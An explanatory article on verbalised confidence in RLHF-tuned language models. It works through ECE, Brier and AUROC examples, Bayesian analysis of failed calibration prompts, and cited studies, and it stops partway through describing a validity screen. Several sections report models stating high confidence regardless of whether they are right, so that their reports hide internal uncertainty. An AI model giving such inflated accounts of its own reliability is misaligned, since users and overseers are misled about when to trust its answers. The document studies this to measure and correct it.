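# Verbalised confidence in RLHF-tuned language models: telling absent uncertainty from unexpressed uncertainty

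## What is verbalised confidence, and how is it checked?

Verbalised confidence is the confidence a language model states, in words or as a number, when someone asks how likely its answer is to be correct. It is one of the easiest uncertainty estimates to obtain, since it needs only a prompt, and much research relies on it. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found 53 papers on the subject since 2022, excluding surveys.

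The models that most people use tend to state high confidence whether they are right or wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models trained to follow instructions 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7 per cent of their confidence reports were 95 or higher, while most of the models got between 59 and 76 per cent of the questions right. This result has at least two possible explanations, which stated confidence alone does not distinguish. The first is absent uncertainty, where the model has no internal signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The second is unexpressed uncertainty, where the model has such a signal in its output probabilities or its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) but still states 95.

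### The rating is text

In an invented example, a user asks a model which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics, and the model answers "Chicago". The correct answer is St. Louis. The user then asks how confident the model is that its answer is correct, from 0 to 100 per cent, and the model replies "95%".

One such miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95 per cent confidence. Judging the ratings requires many questions with known answers.

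The follow-up question in the example has the same form as a template in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Other researchers ask for the answer and the confidence score in one prompt. Cacioli's instruction was "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100", and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a prompt that requests a best guess and a score in a fixed data format. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried both approaches in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They also let models choose from phrases ranging from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", which they converted to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. Researchers still use the method on recent systems, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) covers Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash.

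A confidence rating such as "95%" is text, however the model is asked for it. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary from the text so far; the software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The model generates the rating in the same way as the answer, with the question and answer now part of the input, rather than reading it from a separate gauge. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) write this as $\pi_\theta(c \mid x, r, a)$, where the model $\pi_\theta$ generates the confidence $c$ given the question $x$, its reasoning $r$ and its answer $a$.

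The figure 95 therefore has a probability of its own. A model might assign 0.6 to "95", 0.3 to "90" and the remainder to lower figures. If the software always picks the most likely figure, the user sees 95 but not how the probability was spread. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*. They fine-tune models to rate their answers from 0 to 9, then average the ten digits, weighting each by its probability. This method requires access to the digit probabilities, which a chat window doesn't provide.

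The number can still be informative even though it is generated text, just as generated answers are often right. But someone has to check whether it tracks correctness, because nothing in the way the model produces it guarantees that.

### The training that comes before

A base model is trained only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This training rewards matching the frequencies in the text, and Wang, Hofweber and colleagues note that the probabilities base models give to possible answers are often well calibrated. However, when Cacioli prompted a base model to continue a text, it produced no confidence reports. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, offered a 7-billion-parameter base model five confidence labels, and it used essentially two, "certain" and "no idea". Researchers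 would most like to compare verbalised confidence before and after all the later training, but they often have no usable reports from the base model.

Post-training is all the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. It includes instruction tuning on example replies, training on human preferences, and often reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. A released model labelled "instruct" may have had any mixture of these, so a difference between it and its base model can only be attributed to post-training as a whole. Attributing the difference to one stage requires copies of the model saved between stages.

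For the preference part, developers usually build a reward model. People pick which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and the developers train a model on many such choices to give the preferred answer the higher score. The score represents preference, so it reflects truth only to the extent that the people comparing the answers could recognise it and cared about it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Tian and colleagues point out that this encourages the model to concentrate probability on the most preferred answer, whereas text prediction encourages it to match the relative frequency of the possible answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models favour high stated confidence regardless of answer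 quality. If so, RLHF may also penalise hedging.

### Other sources of a confidence estimate

Asking is one option among several, and which of them a researcher can use depends mostly on who controls the model.

| Source | What it uses | Access needed | Generations per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | The figure or phrase the model states | Text in, text out | One, or two if the rating is a separate request |
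| Output-token probabilities | The probability of the answer's tokens, or of "True" in reply to "is this answer true?" | Token probabilities | One, plus the true-or-false check if used |
| Sampling agreement | How often repeated answers agree in meaning | Text in, text out | Several, often ten |
| Probe | A simple classifier that predicts correctness, or something related, from activations | The model's internals, and labelled examples to train on | One, once the probe exists |

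Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, observe that most deployed models do not expose token probabilities, the seemingly obvious choice. Tian and colleagues had to estimate them by drawing ten answers per question. Where the probabilities are available, researchers must still choose a formula. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, take the geometric mean over the answer's $n$ tokens, $p(y \mid x)^{1/n}$, so that an answer does not score lower just because it is long. The probability also belongs to a single string, so two versions of the same answer, such as "St. Louis" and "St. Louis, Missouri", split the probability between them.

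Sampling agreement deals with that by grouping answers that mean the same thing. It takes about ten times as much computation in the set-up of Ghosh and colleagues, and Tao and colleagues note that it reflects uncertainty about the question more than about the particular answer the user received. Agreement is also perfect when a model repeats the same misconception in all ten samples.

Researchers can use probes only if the model's weights are open or they work for its developer. Interpreting the results also depends on what the probe learned to predict. The probes of Ghosh and colleagues, for example, predict whether sampled answers will disagree, which is different from whether an answer is wrong.

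### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be judged on calibration and discrimination, and a model can do well on one without the other. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives 70 per cent confidence are right. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

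For $N$ answers, let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten or fifteen of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_k$ by the number of answers $n_k$ in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

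The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared error of the individual reports:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, stating a confidence of $c$ gives an expected Brier score of $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$. The second term is zero only when $c = p$, so stating the true probability minimises the expected score.

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. With $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones,

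$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,z_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance.

Here are ten invented answers from one model, which gets six of them right.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | right |
| 2 | 95 | right |
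| 3 | 95 | wrong |
| 4 | 95 | right |
| 5 | 95 | right |
| 6 | 80 | wrong |
| 7 | 80 | right |
| 8 | 80 | right |
| 9 | 80 | wrong |
| 10 | 40 | wrong |

With ten bins, the three stated values fall into three different bins. Accuracy is 0.8 at a confidence of 0.95, 0.5 at 0.80, and 0 at 0.40. That gives

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.235$$

This equals the mean confidence (0.835) minus the accuracy (0.6), as ECE always does when a model is overconfident in every bin. When a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the number of bins can change the ECE. The probe in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, for example, has an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten, on the same data.

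AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 14 of them, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (14 + 4)/24 = 0.75. The stated confidences are far too high, but they still carry some information about which answers to trust.

Suppose the model were replaced by a forecaster who knows only that it is right 60 per cent of the time, and so states 60 for every answer. All ten answers would fall in one bin with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, giving an ECE of zero, which is a perfect score on the usual calibration measure. But all 24 pairs would tie, giving an AUROC of 0.5, so the stated confidence would not help pick out the wrong answers. The forecaster's Brier score would still be 0.240, slightly better than the model's 0.243.

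### Splitting the Brier score

That last result looks perverse until one takes the Brier score apart. Ghosh and colleagues credit the split to the meteorological literature, and to Murphy (1973) in particular. Let $\bar z$ be the overall accuracy, and for each bin let $\bar c_k$ be the confidence and $\bar z_k$ the accuracy. Then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar c_k - \bar z_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar z_k - \bar z)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar z(1-\bar z)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

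The equation is exact when every answer in a bin has the same confidence, as here, and approximate otherwise. Reliability is squared calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is how widely the bins' accuracies spread around the average, and higher is better. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, not on the confidence it reports.

| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier |
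|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.235 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.243 |
| Always states 60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| The model, relabelled | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.180 |

The model scores worse than the constant forecaster because its reliability error slightly outweighs its resolution. In the bottom row, the model's reports are relabelled with the accuracy they turned out to have, so 95 becomes 80, 80 becomes 50, and 40 becomes 0. (In practice, one would work out the relabelling on a separate set of questions.) This removes the calibration error and leaves the ranking unchanged. Relabelling cannot make the constant forecaster separate right answers from wrong ones, because it gives every answer the same value. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration for telling absent from unexpressed uncertainty. An internal signal is, by definition,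 something that separates likely right answers from likely wrong ones, and a low ECE is no evidence of one.

This pattern also appears in real data. Ghosh and colleagues could compare stated confidence, a probe and agreement among ten samples on 842 questions, all using Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The models answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly. Stated confidence had the best ECE with ten bins (0.033, against 0.068 for sampling agreement) but half the resolution of sampling agreement (0.032 against 0.064). Sampling agreement had the best Brier score (0.147, against 0.171 for stated confidence), with the probe in between. Choosing by ECE would therefore have meant picking the least informative of the three measures. The ECE of 0.033 is not evidence that raw percentages are well calibrated, because the stated confidence came from five verbal labels that the researchers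 converted to probabilities and calibrated. In nine of the ten groups of questions, it never rose above 0.50.

Comparing models by Brier score can also mislead, because the score depends on accuracy as well as stated confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the simplest case, a model that always states confidence $q$ and is right a fraction $a$ of the time. Its Brier score is $q^2 + a(1-2q)$. At $q = 0.9$, raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the score from 0.41 to 0.17, although the model's stated confidence has not changed. Similarly, a model that states 95 for everything looks well calibrated by ECE on a set of easy questions where it is right 95 per cent of the time.

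The names of the measures are not standard either. Tian and colleagues square the gaps in their ECE, and their "AUC" is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of questions answered, taking the most confident answers first. Random confidence scores about as high as the model's accuracy on that measure, so their 0.879 for ChatGPT's stated confidence on trivia questions is not equivalent to an AUROC of 0.879.

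## Why can a prompt that fails to lower confidence not show that uncertainty is absent?

When a model gives nearly every answer a confidence of 95, researchers can try a calibration prompt, which is an instruction meant to make verbalised confidence match accuracy, such as "lower your figure when you are unsure". Some use threats instead. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, includes the wording "You will be punished if the answer is not right but you say certain". If the model still states 95 after that, this does not show that it has no uncertainty to report, because a model with a good internal signal of uncertainty could produce the same output.

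To see why, write the stated confidence as a function of three things:

$$c_i = f(s_i, m, h)$$

Suppose the confidence a model states in answer $i$ is $c_i = f(s_i, m, h)$, where $s_i$ is the internal signal for that answer, $m$ is the prompt, and $h$ is the model's habits of speech from training, including which figures it usually gives. The researcher chooses $m$ and sees $c_i$, but does not see $s_i$. If $c_i$ stays the same when $m$ changes, then $f$ is flat in $m$, at least over the prompts tried. The signal $s_i$ may still vary from answer to answer. If $f$ is also flat in $s_i$, even large variation in the signal will not change $c_i$.

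Statisticians would call this a failure of identification. Absent uncertainty and unexpressed uncertainty predict the same data, so collecting more of that data cannot tell them apart.

### Two models with the same reports

Suppose two models answer 100 questions each and get 60 right, and both state a confidence of 95 every time. Model A has no internal signal that tracks whether its answers are right. Model B has a signal that is high on 50 questions, of which the model gets 45 right (90 per cent), and low on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right (30 per cent). A researcher adds a calibration prompt, and both models still state 95 every time.

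Each model's 100 answers all fall in one confidence bin, so its ECE is |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.35. Its right and wrong answers all have the same stated confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Asking 10,000 questions instead of 100 would only produce more reports of 95.

The AUROC of 0.5 describes the reports, and for Model B it would be wrong to treat it as a fact about the model itself. Model B is a plausible case. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested three of the small models whose stated confidence had clustered at the top of the scale, and the probabilities of their answers separated right from wrong with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

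Informative confidence reports are good evidence that a model has an uncertainty signal, because stated confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones only if something in the model carries that information. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports such a case in agents, which are models that act over several steps. Its three methods for eliciting self-reported confidence all gave figures well above the success rate, but the figures were still useful for ranking. Uninformative reports are much weaker evidence that the signal is absent.

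### Five explanations of an unchanged report

The simplest explanation is that there is no signal, as in Model A. The activations and output probabilities then look the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so no instruction about wording can help. A prompt that makes the model check its work might help, but it would be creating a signal rather than revealing one. This explanation is the hardest to confirm, because a probe that finds no signal may have missed one.

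A prompt may also fail to lower confidence because the model has a signal of uncertainty that isn't connected to the confidence it reports. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) comes close to showing this from models' answers alone. The researchers gave each model a person's sex and minimum age, and asked for a predicted age at death and the probability that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A 20-year margin is obviously easier than a 1-year margin, and US life tables supply the true probabilities. The researchers then measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty. A model whose guesses are near the best possible, but whose confidence doesn't vary with difficulty, would get a coefficient of about 1. Claude Haiku 3 got 0.996, with an average confidence of 80 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.092. Haiku was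 given the margin, and its guesses were nearly as good as the life tables allow, but on average its confidence barely changed with difficulty.

A prompt that fails to lower the model's stated confidence shows a disconnection between the input and the report. There may also be a disconnection inside the model, between what it computes about its own answer and what it states. Finding that one requires access to the model's activations, where *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for it.

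A habit of assertion could also override the uncertainty signal. The signal would reach the computation that produces the confidence figure, but a trained tendency towards high numbers would outweigh it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests for such a habit by placing the same answer to a question in either the model's own message or the user's. Models state higher confidence when the answer appears as their own, whether it is right or wrong. Since the answer is the same, the extra confidence cannot come from evidence about the answer. The experiment demonstrates a habit, but does not show that it overrides an uncertainty signal.

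The same ambiguity affects *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study in which six frontier models judged authors' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed between models by large and very reliable amounts, so the figure mainly indicated which model had produced it. A model with an internal uncertainty signal could produce this pattern if a strong reporting habit hid the signal, but so could a model that has no such signal and defaults to a particular number. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that stated confidence may reflect "learned rhetoric".

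Weakening the habit, for instance by intervening on the activations, could help distinguish an overridden signal from a disconnected one. If the signal is overridden, stated confidence should fall mainly for the doubtful answers, whereas if it is disconnected, stated confidence should fall for all answers alike.

The response scale can also lose the signal at the last step. Suppose a model gives the figure "95" a probability of 0.9 after its right answers and 0.6 after its wrong ones. If the software always picks the most likely figure, it prints 95 in both cases. Using only a few points on the scale has a similar effect. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), 37.3 per cent of confidence ratings on a ten-point scale were the maximum, compared with 6.0 per cent of effort ratings at their own extreme. Tasks with more varied confidence ratings had higher AUROC (rank correlation 0.32, p = 0.033), which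 the paper takes as confirmation that crowding at the top harms discrimination. That may be right, but the correlation is modest, and a better signal would itself produce more varied ratings.

Changing the scale seems a natural way to test whether it hides uncertainty, and *Rescaling confidence* (2026) studies scale design, but such a test can fail for unrelated reasons. When Cacioli replaced percentages with ten verbal categories, five of the seven models dropped to between 0.2 and 4.2 per cent accuracy, so the trial provided little evidence about whether the percentage scale had been hiding uncertainty. His conclusion about the clustered percentages is suitably narrow: the results "do not imply that internal uncertainty representations are absent".

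Finally, the model may not follow the instruction, which a control can partly test. If a researcher tells the model to state 50 for every answer and it still states 95, the failed calibration prompt is not evidence about whether the model is uncertain. Passing the control doesn't show that the model can follow the calibration prompt, because stating 50 every time requires no uncertainty signal, whereas "lower your figure when you are unsure" requires the model to identify the doubtful answers and lower its figure for them.

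Some models do respond to such requests. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) reports that adding a short clause asking agents to consider alternative readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts made most set-ups escalate more often, with some loss of accuracy. The paper suggests that the models can express uncertainty when asked. However, the increase could reflect greater caution in general rather than a better ability to tell which cases to escalate.

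These explanations can all be true at once. A weak signal, a strong habit and a coarse scale might each be harmless alone but together lead the model to answer 95 every time.

### Certain and wrong, or no uncertainty at all

In the earlier example, a model answers "Chicago" when asked where the 1904 Olympics took place, and states 95 per cent confidence. It might have a working internal confidence signal that is high for this answer because its training text often mentioned Chicago and those Games together (the city was the original choice). Such a model could be wrongly certain about this question and properly unsure about the next. Another model might have no internal signal that distinguishes good answers from bad on any question. Either model could make this confident mistake, so the mistake alone can't show which kind of model made it.

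Model B makes both kinds of error. Of its 40 wrong answers, 35 come with a low signal, and better reporting of that signal would expose them. The other 5 come with a high signal, so they would remain confident mistakes even if Model B's stated confidence matched its signal perfectly. A researcher who checks confident errors for unexpressed uncertainty should therefore expect to find it in some but not others.

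A model may also fall between the two cases, representing uncertainty but too little of it. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for ranges that should contain the true number 99 per cent of the time, but on average the ranges contained it 65 per cent of the time. They suggest that models behave as if they infer a distribution but sample from its middle and neglect its tails, which would make the ranges too narrow.

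*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found something similar with 95 per cent ranges, which contained the truth at most 44 per cent of the time at any level of reasoning effort. Models without reasoning were about as overconfident, and the paper infers that the problem "originates in uncertainty representation rather than the reasoning process itself". The comparison is evidence against extra reasoning as the cause, but a stated range is also a report. A model with a suitably wide internal distribution and a tendency to state narrow ranges would give the same results.

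Both papers correct the ranges with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to calculate how much to widen them. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* needed ranges two to five times as wide. This correction cannot show whether uncertainty is absent or unexpressed either, because it can bring average coverage up to the target even when the original widths carry no information.

### What the null result does to the probabilities

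A failed prompt is still some evidence, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much. The explanations can be grouped into three hypotheses: uncertainty is absent; it is present but unreportable, that is, something keeps it out of the report under prompts like the one tried; or it is present and reportable. Suppose all three are equally likely beforehand, and the probability of an unchanged report is 0.95 under each of the first two and 0.2 under the third.

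| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of an unchanged report | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.333 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 0.45 |
| Present but unreportable | 0.333 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 0.45 |
| Present and reportable | 0.333 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.10 |

When the prompt fails to lower confidence, the probability of reportable uncertainty falls from a third to about a tenth. Absent and unreportable uncertainty remain equally probable, because the result was equally likely under both.

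Someone who starts out more confident that uncertainty is absent will also end up more confident of it, which can make the result look stronger than it is. With a prior of 0.5 on absence and 0.25 each on reportable and unreportable uncertainty, the probability of absence rises to 0.62. It rises only because reportable uncertainty has become less likely. Absence is still twice as likely as unreportable uncertainty, just as it was before the experiment.

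Trying more prompts doesn't help distinguish absent uncertainty from uncertainty that the model has but can't report. If five prompts fail, and their failures are independent given each hypothesis, then with equal priors the probability of reportable uncertainty falls to about 0.0002, while the other two hypotheses approach 0.5 each. In practice, similar prompts tend to fail together, so the evidence against reportable uncertainty grows more slowly than this.

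The two figures of 0.95 are an assumption that favours absence. A model with no uncertainty signal can still obey an instruction to sound less sure by lowering every confidence figure it reports. If that lowers the probability of an unchanged report under absence to, say, 0.7, the posteriors become 0.38 for absent, 0.51 for unreportable and 0.11 for reportable, so the same null result would favour an unreportable signal over an absent one.

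One measurement that should differ between absent and unreportable uncertainty would do more to distinguish them than any number of further calibration prompts. For example, a test on activations might detect a signal of uncertainty in 80 per cent of the models that have one and give a false alarm in 10 per cent of those that don't. Starting from the posteriors in the table, a positive result would change the probability of absent uncertainty to 0.09, unreportable uncertainty to 0.75 and reportable uncertainty to 0.16.

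### Why a successful prompt can mislead too

Suppose the researcher finds a prompt that lowers both models' stated confidence to 60 for every answer, perhaps by mentioning that models usually get about 60 per cent of such questions right. Both models would then match the earlier forecaster that always states 60. Their ECE would fall from 0.35 to zero, but their AUROC would stay at 0.5.

Model B could do better by stating 90 when its signal is high and 30 when it is low. Its 60 right and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, the two tie in 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 15 × 5 = 75. Counting ties as half gives

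$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1575 + 375}{2400} \approx 0.81$$

| Reports | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, always 95 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.363 |
| Either model, always 60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| Model B, 90 or 30 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.150 |

ECE alone cannot distinguish a prompt that reveals Model B's signal from one that merely leads both models to state a constant confidence closer to their average accuracy.

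In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), models judged whether one variable directly causes another. Asking Gemma-4-E4B-IT to reason step by step reduced the calibration error of its stated confidence on three datasets, but did not consistently improve AUROC. The paper concludes that prompting can bring confidence closer to average accuracy without making it more informative about individual answers.

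Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint stimuli, separates the two things that changed in this example. An observer receives evidence that tends to be stronger when a signal is present, and says "yes" when the evidence passes some threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart the evidence is in the two situations. In the simplest model, with bell curves of equal spread, it is the distance between their means in standard deviations:

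$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{signal}} - \mu_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma}$$

The response criterion is the threshold the observer sets for saying "yes". Paying people more for each correct "yes" makes them say "yes" more readily, which shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity. Making the stimulus fainter reduces sensitivity.

For stated confidence, right answers are the signal, wrong answers are the noise, and the model's internal signal is the evidence for telling them apart. A confidence scale has several criteria, one at each boundary between neighbouring ratings. Model A has zero sensitivity, so the placement of its criteria makes no difference. Model B has decent sensitivity, but all its criteria lie below even the lower of its two internal signal levels, so every answer gets the top rating, 95. A calibration prompt is meant to move the criteria. If Model B then states 60 for every answer,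 the criteria have moved but still don't separate the two levels. If it states 90 for some answers and 30 for others, a criterion now lies between the levels.

This is also why the column of 95s is such weak evidence about sensitivity. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots, for each cut-off, the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers with confidence at or above it. For Model B's signal, a cut-off between the two levels includes 75 per cent of the right answers and 12.5 per cent of the wrong ones. For its reports, a cut-off of 95 includes every answer, and a higher one includes none. Every such curve has these two end points, whether the signal is useless or perfect. Because the reports give no points in between, the curve is a straight line and the AUROC is 0.5.

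A real prompt might do more than shift the criteria. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, acts as a criterion shift, using the probability of the answer as the evidence. Temperature did move the criterion, but raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 also increased the area under the curve by between 0.071 and 0.146, even as accuracy fell. This happened because temperature changes the answers, so the model has a different set to tell apart. A calibration prompt sent with the question may also change the answers. The cleaner design is to fix the answers first and then ask for the ratings in a separate request.

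### A published null result

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) report a large-scale null result in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*. They tested eight models from three families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on questions about medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. They compared more than eight ways of getting a confidence estimate, including step-by-step reasoning, several multi-stage prompts and a prompt that threatens a penalty for overconfidence.

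No prompting strategy in the study consistently improved calibration. Averaged over the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most variants of the confidence prompt did no better than a plain request, and they often did worse. The exception was a group of "Top-K" prompts, which lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on open-ended questions to 0.356, compared with 0.419 for the plain request. The study reports calibration error rather than average confidence, so some prompts may well have changed the models' stated confidence without reliably bringing it closer to their accuracy.

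Byun and colleagues call overconfidence a systematic property of these models, but they do not conclude that the models lack uncertainty. They observe that verbalised confidence may mix instruction-following with real uncertainty, and that badly calibrated confidence scores may still tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence showed this pattern on open-ended questions, with an AUROC of 0.71. InternVL3-8B's was barely better than chance on yes-or-no and other closed questions, with an AUROC of 0.52.

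They corrected the stated confidence with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on questions with known answers. This cut ECE from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones, far more than any prompt did. It left AUROC unchanged, as did the relabelling in the earlier ten-answer example.

They then added a score from methods that detect hallucination, which typically compare a model's outputs before and after a change to the image. On open-ended questions, this raised the AUROC of verbalised confidence by 10.1 percentage points on average. The models' behaviour therefore contained information about their errors that their stated confidence had left out. In at least some of these models, uncertainty was present even though the prompts had failed to lower confidence.

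Liu, Rudner and Cohan (2025) report a related null result in *MetaFaith*. They found that standard prompts only marginally improved the match between a model's hedging and its intrinsic uncertainty. Their design avoids part of the ambiguity because it compares the model's wording with an estimate of its uncertainty, not with accuracy alone. If one accepts that estimate, a mismatch is a failure to express uncertainty accurately.

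### Does an unused signal count as uncertainty?

One might object that Model B isn't really uncertain. People who are unsure hedge, check or decline to bet. If a signal has no effect on the model's statements, perhaps it is only a pattern that a researcher can find in the numbers, and "unexpressed uncertainty" describes the researcher's knowledge rather than the model's.

The life-expectancy test makes this objection hard to dismiss. The words "within 1 year" were in Claude Haiku 3's input. A probe could almost certainly recover them from its activations, and they distinguish likely successes from likely failures. They are therefore an internal signal under a purely informational definition. But it would be odd to say that Haiku doubted its answer merely because it had processed the question.

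Cacioli accepts the informational definition, treating self-monitoring as the degree to which an internal signal separates right answers from wrong ones. This requires no second system to observe the first, and he notes that research on animals uses the same approach. He also concedes that his own signal, the probability of the answer's tokens, measures fluency and is not purely a judgement about correctness. The definition is hard to improve on for measurement because researchers can apply it without first settling what doubt is, but it does not show that the signal plays the role that doubt plays in a person.

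But the objection assumes that the uncertainty signal never affects the model's report, and failed prompts show only that it had no effect under those prompts. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state better-calibrated confidence, and interprets the result as the model expressing more clearly a signal it already had after pretraining. If that is right, the signal could have influenced reports all along, given the right training.

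Stated confidence is also only one kind of behaviour. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) compared what models said they believed with the moves they chose in a chess-like game with hidden information, and found that the two can differ. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) explicitly asked models how likely their answer was to be correct, and found that the figures they gave tracked commitment more than correctness. A signal that is missing from the stated figure might therefore still affect whether a model changes its answer, looks something up or declines to act. If it does, the objection no longer applies, because the signal has some of the same effects as doubt.

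If a signal affected no report, answer or choice under any prompt or training tried so far, the objection would have some merit, and "internal signal" would be the more accurate term. The difference between Models A and B would still matter to whoever runs them, because reviewing the 50 answers for which Model B's signal is low would catch 35 of its 40 errors, while reviewing 50 of Model A's answers, chosen without such a signal, would catch about 20.

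## How much does the answer depend on how confidence is asked for?

A model that states 95 for nearly every answer under one prompt may give lower and more varied figures under another. Researchers have found that the stated figure can change with the scale, the wording, the apparent author of the answer and the amount of reasoning before the rating. Cacioli asked for confidence in about the plainest way possible when he studied saturation, in which nearly all confidence reports fall at the top of the scale.

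### A preregistered study of saturation

Cacioli registered his predictions and decision rules publicly on 15 April 2026, so that he could not adjust them to fit the results. He tested seven models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters: two versions of Llama, two of Qwen, one each of Mistral and Gemma, and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model. He used 524 questions from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions.

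He predicted that, on average, more than 60 per cent of the reports would be 95 or higher. The average was 91.7 per cent, as mentioned earlier, and individual models ranged from 72.4 to 96.8 per cent. He also expected the probability of an answer's tokens to predict its stated confidence poorly. In the median model, it explained about 6 per cent of the variation in stated confidence on held-out questions, partly because the reports hardly varied and so left little to predict.

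His main prediction was that at least four of the seven models would fail a validity screen, and all seven did. The screen is based on checks in clinical personality questionnaires for response patterns that make the scores meaningless, such as answering "true" to almost everything. It treats a confidence of 50 or more as high and anything less as low, then counts right and wrong answers in each group. Here are invented counts for three models that each get 320 of 500 questions right.

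| Model | Right, high | Wrong, high | Right, low | Wrong, low | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 316 | 172 | 4 | 8 | Invalid |
| D | 280 | 174 | 40 | 6 | Invalid |
| E | 288 | 99 | 32 | 81 | Valid |

The screen runs in this order:

1. If a model uses fewer than three different figures, or more than 95 per cent of its reports fall in one group, the verdict is "Invalid" and the screen stops. Model C fails here, because 488 of its 500 reports (97.6 per cent) are high.
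2. If any of the four counts is below 5, the verdict is "Insufficient". Models D and E pass.
3. The screen records the share of reports in the larger group, which is 90.8 per cent for D and 77.4 per cent for E. This step cannot fail a model.
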